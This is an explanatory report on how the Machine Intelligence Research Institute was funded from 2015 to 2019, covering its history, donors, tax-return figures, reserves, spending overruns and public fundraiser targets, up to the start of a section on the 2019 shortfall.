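# How the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was funded from 2015 to 2019

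## MIRI, its research and its donors before 2015

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that does theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Between 2015 and 2019, its yearly contributions (gifts and grants, excluding investment income and fees) rose from $1.6 million to a peak of $5.8 million, and its spending rose from $1.7 million to $6.1 million. During this period, several experts who reviewed its research doubted that it was worth much. MIRI held no public fundraiser after 2019 until December 2025, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), so 2019 is a natural stopping point for this report.

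### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI on July 27, 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The "singularity" was a hoped-for moment when machines would surpass human intelligence and begin to improve themselves, and the founders meant to build such a machine. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki, Yudkowsky realized only over the next few years that a superintelligent machine would not necessarily share human morality. The institute then began to work on making such a machine safe.

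For its first dozen years the institute was better at gathering an audience than at producing research. It moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005 and from 2006 ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of essays on clear thinking, first on the blog Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong, which he set up in 2009. Financial controls were weak, and in November 2009 an intern discovered that a former contractor had embezzled $118,803. Luke Muehlhauser, who arrived as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November, worked to make the institute more professional. Six months after Muehlhauser became director, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the institute on LessWrong.

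In December 2012 Singularity University bought the Summit. The institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two organizations, and became MIRI in January 2013. It deliberately chose a name that says little about what it does, because researchers had said that they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan" (MIRI 2013). A separate nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality, had meanwhile taken over the institute's courses in reasoning, so with the Summit sold, MIRI was left with research.

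In April 2013 MIRI (2013) announced that it would put less effort into outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of what it then called Friendly AI. It did so partly because groups at Oxford and Cambridge had begun outreach on the same subject, with a university prestige that MIRI could not match. MIRI also reasoned that mathematicians can take an interest in a crisply stated problem without first accepting that AI might endanger the world, whereas readers of essays on AI strategy have to accept a string of disputed assumptions. Its example was a draft result on its blog, on which the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers had commented within hours. MIRI thus hoped to gain academic standing from the change as well as theorems. The change was also cheap to try, since a small workshop cost about $5,000.

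The notes in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) record that Yudkowsky told Karnofsky the strategy was to bring together people who could map out the theoretical problems and "find enough money to fund them". MIRI published roughly as much technical research in 2013 as in all earlier years combined, according to the research part of its *2013 in Review*.

Muehlhauser left in the spring of 2015 for a research post at GiveWell, as he announced in MIRI's *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (2015). GiveWell then housed the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna that later became MIRI's largest supporter. Nate Soares, who had joined MIRI as a researcher in April 2014, took over as director and held the post throughout its years of growth.

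### Agent foundations

MIRI's main research program in these years was agent foundations, mathematical work on how an ideal reasoner and decision-maker would behave. One of its problems is logical uncertainty, the question of what probability a reasoner should give to a mathematical claim that it has neither proved nor refuted. For example, logic alone settles whether the trillionth digit of π is a 7, but a reasoner who has not computed the digit should give this a probability of about 1/10. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth the probability 1 and every logical falsehood 0, so in effect it assumes a reasoner who has already worked out all of mathematics. MIRI (2016), reviewing its work of the year before, described two conditions that a reasoner's probabilities should meet. First, if claims A and B cannot both be true (say, "this program outputs a 3" and "this program outputs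 a 7"), then P(A) + P(B) ≤ 1, even before anyone runs the program. Second, the probabilities should follow observed patterns. After seeing enough digits of π, the reasoner should guess that 3 and 8 turn up equally often, although mathematicians had not proved it. In 2015 MIRI's researchers found an algorithm for each condition, but the two algorithms seemed incompatible. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues reconciled the conditions in September 2016 in the paper "Logical Induction". A machine faces a similar problem when it tries to predict what another program, or an improved version of itself, will do, because the answer follows from the code but the machine cannot work it all out in advance.

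Many machine-learning researchers doubted that this research would be useful. The systems making fast progress were neural networks, which learn from examples, and people building a neural network cannot use a theorem about an ideal reasoner to decide what to do differently. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Daniel Dewey, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, suggested in 2017 that work on AI that learns from human behavior might be a more practical route to alignment.

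### The donors MIRI already had

Before 2015, MIRI relied on two fundraising drives a year and a few large gifts. According to MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016), over the previous five years it raised an average of about $340,000 in its summer drive, $250,000 in its winter drive, and $1 million in the year as a whole. About 40% of the money therefore came from outside the drives.

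Most of the drives relied on matching, in which a sponsor adds money in proportion to what other donors give. The sponsors' own money could be a large part of the reported total, as it was in the summer drive of 2014. MIRI's *2014 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2014) reports that more than 100 donors took part and that the total passed $400,000. But $200,000 of that came from three sponsors: Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, and two other longtime donors, Edwin Evans and Rick Schwall. Muehlhauser's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reports that the winter drive raised $200,000 with a little over 80 donors. Half of it was matching money from the Thiel Foundation.

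PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel had supported the institute longer than any other large donor. He sponsored a $100,000 matching drive in the winter of 2005–06 and joined the institute's board of advisors in February 2006. He gave $250,000 in 2013. According to Muehlhauser's figures in MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), Thiel's foundation gave about $150,000 outright and $100,000 in matching funds in 2014, together about a fifth of that year's $1,237,557 in contributions. The support stopped in 2015, and MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists the foundation's total gifts as $1,627,000.

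Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, reported that Thiel's donations had ended but gave no reason. Thiel came close to giving one much later, in a talk at the Oxford Union that a blogger transcribed in New Savanna's *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023). He recalled that when he reconnected with the group around 2015, its members no longer seemed to be pushing AI forward as fast. The mood had shifted "from transhumanism to Luddite", from wanting technology to remake humanity to wanting to slow technology down. He did not say that this was why he stopped giving, and his memory may have been colored by a gloomy 2022 post by Yudkowsky, which he read to the audience. He and Yudkowsky are clearly estranged, however. In a September 2025 lecture, as reported in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*, Thiel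 named Yudkowsky as the kind of person the Antichrist would be in this century.

Jed McCaleb made the largest single gift MIRI had received up to that time. He had founded the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox and later created Ripple, a payment network with its own cryptocurrency, XRP. In late 2013 Muehlhauser decided that MIRI should accept XRP and wrote to McCaleb for advice. Muehlhauser recounted in CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity* that McCaleb replied he had already been thinking of giving MIRI some. MIRI's books show $526,316 from him in 2013 and $104,822 in 2014.

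Such a gift is hard to manage because its value changes daily and it takes time to sell. MIRI converted some of the XRP into dollars and bitcoin, sold some to its own supporters and kept much of the rest as an investment. By late March 2014 it had sold about a quarter of its XRP for roughly $227,000. At that rate the whole holding would have sold for about $900,000, well above the gift's value on the day McCaleb made it. Muehlhauser credited the gift with letting the research program advance sooner than he had planned. The gift also makes the trend in contributions harder to interpret, because they fell from 2013 to 2014 but grew slightly if McCaleb's gifts are excluded.

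Most of the many small gifts in 2014 came on May 6, during SV Gives, a 24-hour online appeal for Silicon Valley charities. Its rules suited MIRI, which had a few hundred very committed supporters. Every hour, a sponsor paid $2,000 to the charity with the most individual donors in that hour. The minimum gift was $10, and one person could give again every hour. Bourgon asked supporters to give $10 in each hour they were awake, and he asked those abroad to give during the early morning hours in California, when other charities' donors would be asleep. MIRI won the hourly prize about twenty times and ended the day with $110,245 in donations and $61,330 in prizes and matching funds, according to the hour-by-hour record in its *Liveblogging the SV Gives Fundraiser*.

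Microsoft (2014) put the day's total across all charities at 21,869 donations and about $8 million. MIRI received about 2,000 of those donations, or 9%, and about 2% of the money. The prizes were a real gain for MIRI because they were paid for by sponsors who would not normally have supported it. The day is much weaker evidence of wider public support, since MIRI had counted only about 250 separate donors by late afternoon. The day also increased MIRI's number of first-time donors in 2014, so the number of new donors fell in 2015 even though contributions grew by 28%.

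Early in 2014 Muehlhauser surveyed nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 to find out who MIRI's regular supporters were. He reported the results in the fundraising part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014). Of about 35 who replied, 21 had first come across MIRI through Yudkowsky's blog posts and another four through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, his long work of online fan fiction. Nearly all said they thought the mission highly important, and about half also mentioned the new technical research.

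Muehlhauser added that MIRI found it very difficult to win donors who had not already spent time around certain ideas, such as effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. So he stopped trying hard to raise money from strangers. MIRI would first point new contacts toward the communities that discussed these ideas, and hope for donations later. This was probably sensible for a small charity with an odd-sounding cause, but it meant that the donors and the researchers drew many of their ideas from the same writers. Institutional funders might have brought in an outside judgment, but MIRI began applying for grants in late 2013 and had received none by April 2014.

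### The attention of 2014 and early 2015

In the summer of 2014 Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher and MIRI adviser, published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines far more capable than people and the difficulty of controlling them. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk spoke publicly about such risks the same year. In December the computer scientist Eric Horvitz funded a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford, and Muehlhauser noticed that two of its 18 sample research areas overlapped with MIRI's. He wrote in his review of 2014 that MIRI had cut its own outreach and that attention to its concerns had grown massively, mostly through the efforts of others.

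Tallinn, who had been giving to MIRI for years, was also a founder of the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit concerned with risks to humanity's survival. From January 2 to 5, 2015, the institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, which Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Soares attended with leading AI researchers. In an open letter that followed, academics and people from industry called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". By that summer MIRI (2015) was telling donors that a significant portion of the research agenda attached to the letter drew on its own work. MIRI was raising money when it wrote this, but the agenda did cite it prominently. By then the Future of Life Institute had also begun to give out $10 million in research grants, some of it to MIRI.

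All this changed what MIRI could plausibly ask for. MIRI planned around its runway, the time it could keep going on its reserves at its expected rate of spending. In 2015 it wanted to hire while keeping twelve months of runway. That takes $1 million in reserves for an organization that spends $1 million a year and $2 million for one that spends twice as much, so a growing charity has to add to its reserves just to keep the same runway. Early in 2016 MIRI estimated that its plans would require close to $2 million a year by the middle of 2017, about double what it was used to, and it had just lost Thiel as a donor.

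Contributions to MIRI kept growing even though people who knew the field disagreed about whether its research was useful. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, became a research adviser to MIRI in 2015. In 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $500,000 while expressing "strong reservations" about MIRI's research.

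## Income, spending and reserves from 2014 to 2019

Contributions to MIRI rose every year from 2014 to 2017 and then fell for two years, while its spending rose throughout. The table below gives figures from its Forms 990, the public tax returns that US charities file each year, as listed on the *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* page of ProPublica's nonprofit database. Net assets are everything MIRI owned minus everything it owed. The last column gives MIRI's runway, which is its net assets divided by the following year's expenses.

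| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Net assets at year-end | Runway at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1,237,556 | $947,787 | $2,186,119 | 1.3 years |
| 2015 | $1,584,114 | $1,652,563 | $2,256,838 | 1.3 years |
| 2016 | $2,277,661 | $1,764,736 | $3,103,359 | 1.5 years |
| 2017 | $5,846,451 | $2,123,167 | $7,646,931 | 2.1 years |
| 2018 | $5,518,515 | $3,660,550 | $8,905,891 | 1.5 years |
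| 2019 | $4,548,281 | $6,050,067 | $8,620,818 | 1.1 years |

MIRI received 2.9 times as much in contributions in 2019 as in 2015 and spent 3.7 times as much. Over the five years it received $19.8 million in contributions and spent $15.3 million, and most of the difference dates from 2017. Contributions jumped that year, mainly because of cryptocurrency gifts and a larger grant from Open Philanthropy, and MIRI spent only 36 cents for every dollar it received. It had raised about $3.16 million when it opened its year-end fundraiser (MIRI 2017), so about $2.7 million arrived in the last weeks of the year, leaving little time to spend it that year. Spending rose 72% in 2018 and 65% in 2019, when it reached $1.33 for every dollar of contributions.

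MIRI's finances were much tighter before 2017. Spending rose by 74% in 2015, when the research team doubled from three people to six, and revenue exceeded expenses by only $6,794 that year. After a disappointing fundraiser in the fall of 2016, MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) warned supporters that the $1.73 million received so far would not cover that year's expenses. Gifts of about $430,000 in December then helped produce a surplus of $594,116 for the year. According to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), the December gifts exceeded those of either of the previous two Decembers, when MIRI was running winter fundraisers.

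### Why the totals differ

For most years, MIRI's own totals agree closely with its tax returns. MIRI put its 2015 contributions at $1,584,109, which is $5 less than the return. Its 2016 total was $7,539 higher than the return, and its 2017 total, given in *2017 in review* (2018), was $3,049 higher. Early estimates were less reliable. In January 2016, MIRI thought it had received about $1.3 million in grants and contributions during 2015, some $280,000 less than its later total.

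MIRI's income for 2018 is harder to establish because at least three different totals have been reported. In its review of the year, MIRI reported raising just over $5.1 million. Its tax return lists $5.52 million in contributions and $5.71 million in total revenue, while its audited accounts list total revenue of $4.92 million.

Most of this has a simple explanation. The return's total revenue includes $146,052 in investment income, $30,455 from book sales and $13,367 from selling securities at a profit, as well as the contributions. The audited total is lower because of $788,889 in unrealized losses, meaning a fall in the value of investments that MIRI still held. The auditors counted these losses against the year's revenue. Form 990 leaves them out of revenue and subtracts them separately when it works out the change in net assets. The full return, reproduced in Siviq's *Machine Intelligence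 Research Institute Inc*, has a reconciliation in which the losses account for the whole difference:

$5,708,399 − $788,889 = $4,919,510

The auditors and the tax preparers therefore agreed on how much donors had given. The tax return lists the losses as a single sum, so it does not show how much came from cryptocurrency and how much from other investments.

The gap of roughly $400,000 between MIRI's own total and the contributions on its return is harder to explain. MIRI warned that its totals could differ "slightly" from the audited statements because it tracked donations differently for its own purposes. The gaps in 2016 and 2017 were slight, but the gap in 2018 was about 8%. One possible cause is money for AI Impacts, a research group on AI forecasting that MIRI housed but that had its own funds. In its fundraising post that November, MIRI (2018) left this money out of its running total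 for the year. If the annual review did the same, that would explain part of the gap, but the review does not mention leaving the money out.

On the balance sheet, restricted net assets, which MIRI could use only for purposes or at times that donors had specified, rose by $385,134 in 2018. This is close to the size of the gap, but the match may be a coincidence. About $96,000 of the rise was probably the unspent part of an Open Philanthropy grant for retraining people to work on alignment, and MIRI did include that grant in its own list of the year's income. The cause of the gap remains unknown. The tax return's figure is better for comparing years because it follows the same rules each time.

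MIRI also reported two figures for its 2018 expenses, $3.75 million in its review and $3.66 million on the return. It explained in advance that the review counted the cost of renovating a new office as money spent, whereas the formal accounts would treat the renovation as an asset and spread its cost over several years. The return is consistent with this explanation, since the book value of MIRI's premises and equipment rose by $137,303 during the year, enough to cover the gap of about $90,000.

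California law requires a charity that raises more than $2 million in a year to have its accounts audited, and MIRI first passed this mark in 2016. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an accountant's review for each year from 2012 to 2015 and an auditor's report for each year since. In a review, the accountant mainly questions management and checks that the figures are plausible, while an auditor tests them against evidence such as bank records. MIRI had switched in 2014 to accrual accounting, which records income when an organization becomes entitled to it, even if the money arrives later. Figures for 2013 and earlier are therefore not strictly comparable with those in the table.

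### Runway in hindsight and in MIRI's forecasts

The runway figures in the table divide MIRI's net assets at the end of each year by its spending in the following year. For example, MIRI had $7.65 million in net assets at the end of 2017 and spent $3.66 million in 2018, which gives a runway of 2.1 years. At the time, MIRI had to use forecast spending instead.

At the end of 2015, the two methods produced similar estimates of MIRI's runway. *MIRI's 2015 Winter Fundraiser* (2015) put it at twelve months as of January 1, 2016, with a planned budget of $1,825,000. After the fundraiser, MIRI described its runway as over a year. The estimate from the tax returns is 1.3 years.

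Two years later MIRI decided that it had become too large to be comfortable with one year of runway and raised its goal to a year and a half. At that point, just before the December gifts, it expected its reserves and the next installment of the Open Philanthropy grant to leave only about nine months of runway at the start of 2019 if hiring went to plan. With the gifts, its net assets at the end of 2017 would have lasted 2.7 years at the $2.8 million it then expected to spend in 2018, or 2.1 years at the rate it actually spent.

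MIRI again spent more than it had planned in 2019 and 2020, so its reserves covered less time than its budgets implied. In November 2018 it estimated that it had about 1.5 years of reserves, based on a 2019 budget of $4.8 million. Its net assets at the end of December would have lasted 1.9 years at that rate, but only 1.5 years at the rate it actually spent in 2019. In late 2019 MIRI (2019) wanted to enter 2020 with 1.25 to 1.5 years of cash reserves and expected to do so if it raised $1 million in that winter's fundraiser. Its net assets at the end of 2019 would have lasted just under 1.3 years at the $6.8 million it planned to spend in 2020. It spent $7.7 million, so the table shows 1.1 years.

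Net assets also overstate what an organization can spend at short notice. Of MIRI's $8.9 million at the end of 2018, about $7.6 million was cash and investments. Another $1.1 million was owed or pledged to MIRI, and the rest was mostly office improvements, equipment and prepaid costs, minus its debts. Cash and investments alone would have covered about 1.3 years of spending, compared with 1.5 years for all net assets. Some of the investments could also lose value quickly, as the losses in 2018 had shown.

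MIRI's net assets were 3.8 times as large at the end of 2019 as at the end of 2015, but its runway was slightly shorter because the organization had become much more expensive to run. It had kept nearly all of the reserves it built up in 2017 and 2018.

### Hiring plans before the windfall

In 2016 and 2017, MIRI had trouble spending as much as it planned. In September 2016 it expected to spend about $1.75 million that year instead of the budgeted $1.825 million, because it had taken on fewer new researchers than expected (MIRI 2016). In April 2017 it forecast spending of $2.25 million for the year, but it spent just under $2.1 million. The largest shortfall came from the departure of the researchers working on an agenda for aligning machine-learning systems.

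Agent foundations researchers were hard to replace because they had to work very independently and share MIRI's sense of which problems were worth attacking. In early 2017 MIRI began new lines of research that involved more programming and experiments. It could hire software engineers for this work, a much larger group, and it no longer required as close a match in research taste.

This changed how large MIRI thought it could become. In September 2016, it had 7 technical research staff and planned to level off at 13 to 17, with a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year. In its 2017 fundraising post, MIRI dropped this limit and said it wanted to hire about ten research staff, mostly engineers, over the next two years. If it succeeded, it expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019.

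When MIRI announced the plan, it had already received a single cryptocurrency gift of $1.01 million and the first $1.25 million of the new Open Philanthropy grant, and the plan depended on this money. The fundraiser then brought in twice its highest target, which was meant to pay for hiring at about double the planned speed or for higher salaries. MIRI therefore began 2018 with far more money than its plan required.

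### What the extra money bought

MIRI spent just over $3.75 million in 2018 by its own count, about a third more than it had forecast. It had not expected to spend that much even in 2019. MIRI attributed the increase to "bonus" support, which had let it do more recruiting.

MIRI's main new recruiting method was AI Risk for Computer Scientists, free workshops for programmers and computer scientists considering work on alignment. MIRI ran eight of them in 2018. One of that year's participants joined the staff full-time, four became interns, and MIRI thought around ten more had a good chance of joining within a year. It also hosted nine research interns for an average of two and a half months, which cost about $170,000, or roughly $19,000 each. MIRI wanted interns with engineering skills and had to compete with their other offers.

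MIRI spent around $300,000 on a new office in Berkeley. Few suitable places were available, and the lease on the best one had to start on November 1, 2018, two months before MIRI could move in. Its open layout was also poorly suited to work that required concentration. MIRI took the office early and paid to renovate it. It wrote that with its original budget, it would almost certainly have ended up somewhere much worse.

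MIRI also raised salaries. Some staff had asked for low pay to keep the organization's costs down, and MIRI decided that this no longer made sense at its new size. Its tax returns show that Soares, the executive director, received $70,000 in 2017, $93,333 in 2018 and $128,290 in 2019. MIRI also became willing to pay for senior people, especially Edward Kmett, a well-known developer in the programming language Haskell, who joined in 2018. His pay of $428,513 in 2019 was about 7% of MIRI's spending that year.

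MIRI included $54,000 in retraining grants to two people in its list of additional spending. This money came from the restricted Open Philanthropy grant, so it should not count as a use of the windfall. The internships and the office together come to about $470,000, half of the $950,000 by which MIRI exceeded its forecast. Workshops, staff visas and small overruns elsewhere account for much of the rest, but MIRI did not give separate figures for these. The return lists $273,568 for conferences and meetings of all kinds.

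Siviq also lists the return's expenses by purpose. MIRI spent about 72% of the 2018 total on programs, 28% on management and only $23,500 on fundraising, which was less than half a cent for every dollar of contributions. A charity has some discretion in how it divides staff time between these categories, but MIRI was evidently not spending heavily to find donors.

MIRI's hiring plan largely succeeded, after the organization had repeatedly fallen short of smaller targets. MIRI added three research staff in 2018, well short of the pace it needed. In its review of that year, it lowered its expectation from ten hires by the end of 2019 to between six and eight, although it still thought nine or ten possible. In December 2019 MIRI reported that it was up eight, with a ninth due to start in February 2020 and bring the research team to 20. One of these people was on a six-month trial.

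MIRI had expected to need a budget of $3.5 million in 2019 if its hiring plan succeeded. It spent $6.05 million, 73% more, despite hiring slightly fewer people than planned. This was partly because it had chosen to pay better and occupy better offices. It may also have underestimated from the beginning how much ten good engineers would cost, since the 2017 post said that it was generally happy to pay excellent applicants whatever they needed.

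### The overspend and deficit of 2019

MIRI raised its forecast for 2019 spending a year after first making it, and still spent more than it expected. In November 2018 it put the likely total at $4.8 million, within a range of $4.4 million to $5.5 million. The estimate excluded the cost of moving as the organization grew, so the real total was likely to be somewhat higher. Nearly all the uncertainty in the model came from how many people MIRI would hire. MIRI acknowledged in a footnote that the model did not account for its tendency to spend more when fundraising went well, as had happened in 2018. This was probably a more important weakness.

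A year later MIRI acknowledged that spending of around $6 million was outside the published range, but said internal estimates revised early in 2019 had come closer. It had listed what the additional money bought in 2018, but did not do so for 2019. Since it had hired fewer people than its goal, the number of hires alone is unlikely to explain the excess. The tax returns show that salaries, including those of executives, rose by $1.27 million between 2018 and 2019, a little over half of the $2.39 million increase in total spending. ProPublica's summary does not break down the rest.

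MIRI had revenue of $4.76 million in 2019 and ran a deficit of $1,293,302, its first since 2011, when the shortfall was $9,388. The 2019 deficit would have used up more than half of MIRI's reserves at the end of 2015. It was much less serious in 2019 because MIRI had run surpluses totaling $5.9 million over the previous two years.

Net assets fell by $285,073 during the year, about $1 million less than the deficit. Some item outside the year's revenue and expenses must have made up the difference. Unrealized investment gains could have done so, just as losses had the opposite effect in 2018, but ProPublica gives no figure to confirm this.

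MIRI's rule of thumb for keeping its finances stable was to "make enough each year to pay for the next year". Whether it met this standard depended heavily on how well it predicted its spending. Its 2018 contributions were enough to cover the $4.8 million forecast for 2019, by either MIRI's own total or the tax return's, but not what it actually spent that year. Its 2019 contributions would have paid for only 59% of its 2020 expenses.

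Despite the deficit, MIRI planned in December 2019 to add about ten more research staff by the end of 2021 and expected its spending to keep rising as the team grew. It could draw on its reserves for a while, but to sustain a budget of nearly $7 million a year, it needed contributions larger than any it had yet received. Contributions reached that level in 2020, when donors gave $7.63 million and MIRI ended the year with a surplus of $124,200.

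## The public fundraisers and their targets

MIRI held six public fundraisers between 2015 and 2019, each lasting between a month and six and a half weeks, and showed the running total on its website. For the first five, it listed several targets and explained what it would do if donations reached each one, mostly in terms of how many people it could hire and how long its reserves would last. The last fundraiser had a single target. The table gives the totals MIRI first announced.

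| Drive | Targets | Total raised | Donors | Highest target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | $250,000; $500,000; $1.5 million; $3 million; $6 million | $631,957 | 263 | $500,000 |
| Winter 2015 | $150,000; $450,000; $1 million; $6 million | $351,298 | 175 | $150,000 |
| Fall 2016 | $750,000; $1 million; $1.25 million | $589,316 | 247 | None |
| December 2017 | $625,000; $850,000; $1.25 million | $2,504,625 | 358 | $1.25 million |
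| Winter 2018 | $500,000; $1.2 million | $951,817 | 348 | $500,000 |
| December 2019 | $1 million | $601,120 | At least 259 | None |

The running totals could include money that had not yet arrived. In 2016, for example, MIRI counted employers' matching contributions and pledges to give later in the year (MIRI, 2016). MIRI also corrected its figures afterward. Most of the changes were tiny, but MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) lowered the winter 2015 total to $328,148.

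### From matching to multiple targets

In earlier summer drives, some of MIRI's biggest donors had pledged matching money on the condition that other people gave too, according to MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*. MIRI dropped this arrangement in the summer of 2015. Soares (2015) wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the large donors who would normally have put up matching funds were giving to the drive directly. The 2015 total can therefore be compared with earlier totals, which also included the matching donors' money. It beat the previous record by more than $200,000, partly because many more people gave between $5,000 and $50,000.

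MIRI had decided early in 2015 to prepare for growth, and it used the targets to find out how fast it could afford to grow. With $250,000, it could keep a twelve-month runway and add one to three researchers to the five it already employed or had signed up. With $500,000, it could expand to about ten core researchers and hire one or two specialists in type theory, a field between mathematics and computer science. With $1.5 million, it would have recruited mathematicians from around the world, and with $6 million, it would have started separate teams to try different approaches to the alignment problem.

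The drive passed $500,000, which meant MIRI could afford its plan, but hiring took much longer than the target implied. Soares had written of reaching ten core researchers over the year. Early in 2017 MIRI had seven, and it had put off hiring a type theorist for at least another six months.

MIRI's lowest target that winter was more modest, at $150,000, which it needed to keep its current operations and runway steady into early 2016. With $450,000, it would be much more confident that it could sustain its growth and might skip the next summer's drive, according to *MIRI's 2015 Winter Fundraiser*. It raised about $100,000 less than $450,000 but still skipped the summer drive.

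### The shortfall of 2016

In 2016 MIRI replaced its summer and winter drives with a single one, from September 16 to October 31, to spend less time raising money. It advised people who usually gave in December to pledge early or give outside the drive. The $750,000 target would let it carry out its growth plans with some caution. At $1 million it could take more risks in hiring, and at $1.25 million it could hire faster than expected without much danger of its runway falling below a year.

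With 12 days left and three-quarters of the fundraiser over, MIRI had raised $257,000, about a third of its lowest target. The figure comes from *What MIRI does, and why* (Yudkowsky 2016), an email to the financier Jeffrey Epstein, a convicted sex offender who had asked about the organization. In it, Yudkowsky gave two possible reasons for the slow progress: fall might be a worse time to ask than MIRI had thought, and donors might have heard about Open Philanthropy's $500,000 grant and concluded that MIRI needed less from them. Yudkowsky has since written that, as he understood it, MIRI turned down an offer of money from Epstein.

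With four days left in the drive, Soares wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, where MIRI (2016) had also posted its appeal, that MIRI had raised around $384,000. He estimated that this was 35% to 60% of what he would have expected from past drives. He said he would be concerned if donors were leaving MIRI's funding to Open Philanthropy, or if they had taken something Open Philanthropy did as a signal to scale back. Another forum user suggested that Open Philanthropy's critical review of MIRI's research had made MIRI's supporters less enthusiastic.

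About $205,000 then arrived in the last four days, more than a third of the final total, but MIRI still finished about $160,000 short of its target. Its supporters seem to habitually give late, since MIRI received 71% of individual donors' money in the December 2025 drive on or after December 25. A low total halfway through one of these drives is therefore weak evidence that the drive will fail.

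After the 2016 drive, MIRI thought the gap meant either that many donors were waiting until the end of the year or that support was falling significantly. It leaned toward the first explanation, but its preliminary data supported this only weakly. The answer would affect how quickly MIRI could hire. It had more promising researchers than it could afford to take on for three-month trials, and estimated that an additional $75,000 a year would probably pay for one more trial over the next 18 months. If donors made up the gap by the end of the year, MIRI could treat their support as stable and use new donations to hire researchers fairly quickly. If they did not, it would need a larger reserve before it grew much.

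Donors had closed the gap by December 22, and they gave about $430,000 over the whole month, more than two and a half times the shortfall. MIRI (2017) found signs that this money came from existing supporters who had waited to give rather than from new ones. Some donors may have responded to public recommendations of MIRI that month, including one from two Open Philanthropy staff members. In dollar terms, MIRI retained 89% of its 2015 donors' support, compared with an average of 46% across a sample of US charities.

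The year's total also makes it unlikely that the Open Philanthropy grant displaced much other funding. Soares had projected revenue of $1.6 million to $2 million for 2016 without the grant. MIRI received $1,785,200 from other sources, near the middle of that range and 13% more than its total for 2015. Blake Borgeson gave $300,000 of this, so the total could hide a small loss of other gifts.

MIRI held its next three drives at the end of the year, though it had imagined holding its one yearly drive each September.

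### How MIRI set its targets in 2017 and 2018

MIRI set its 2017 targets with the aim of having a year and a half of runway at the start of 2019. This meant estimating how much donors would give over the next 13 months. MIRI assumed that the 2018 drive would raise about as much as the 2017 drive, and that gifts outside the drives would add about the same amount again. On this assumption, each dollar raised in the 2017 drive would mean three dollars in total donations by the start of 2019. MIRI (2017) explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that the estimate excluded Open Philanthropy's support. It also excluded large surprise gifts, which MIRI thought it unwise to count on.

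MIRI's published figures are enough to reconstruct its middle target of $850,000, which was meant to pay for its full two-year hiring plan. MIRI expected to spend $3.5 million in 2019 if the plan succeeded, so a year and a half of runway would take $5.25 million. Its reserves and the next installment of the Open Philanthropy grant would cover about nine months, or $2.625 million. Donors would have to supply the other $2.625 million, a third of which is $875,000. The $25,000 difference from the actual target probably comes from rounding the nine months.

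The other two targets corresponded to different rates of hiring. Raising $625,000 implied about $1.9 million in ordinary gifts by the start of 2019. With that, MIRI could follow its hiring plan in 2018 but would probably have to slow or stop hiring in 2019. Raising $1.25 million implied $3.75 million, enough for faster hiring or higher pay.

The one-third assumption was much closer to the way people actually gave than the one MIRI had made a year earlier. Excluding grants, MIRI had then expected about four-fifths of its donations to come during the 2016 drive and only a fifth during the following ten months or so. If the drive had raised $750,000, that split would have meant less than $190,000 in other gifts before the next September, but MIRI received more than twice that in December 2016 alone. Even in 2015, when MIRI held two drives, they brought in only about two-thirds of its non-grant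 income.

It also held up fairly well afterward. Excluding money from Open Philanthropy, the 2017 drive brought in about 40% of what MIRI received from then until the end of 2018. This was partly luck, because the three parts of that total were far from equal. The 2017 drive raised $2.5 million, gifts outside the drives in 2018 came to about $2.7 million, and the 2018 drive raised less than $1 million.

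Cryptocurrency made up 66% of the money raised in the 2017 drive. Near the end, Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave more than $760,000 in cryptocurrency. But MIRI would have reached its lowest target even without the largest gifts. According to MIRI (2018), 42 people gave between $5,000 and $50,000 each, for a total of $631,595. Another 75 gave between $500 and $5,000 each, totaling $113,556, and most of the remaining donors gave less than $500.

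In 2018 MIRI based its targets on its rule of thumb of raising each year what it would spend the next. By November 25 it had received about $4.3 million, and it expected to spend $4.8 million in 2019, so it set a first target of $500,000. Its second target, $1.2 million, would bring the total to $5.5 million, the top of its forecast range. MIRI needed only $100,000 to reach the bottom of the range, but it thought that publishing this target could mislead people about how much it hoped to spend (MIRI 2018). The fundraiser brought in nearly twice its first target.

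### Explanations for the 2019 miss

The 2019 drive raised about $400,000 less than its $1 million goal. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) lists eight possible reasons for the shortfall and says MIRI did not know how much each one mattered. Some of these reasons can be checked against figures from the earlier drives.

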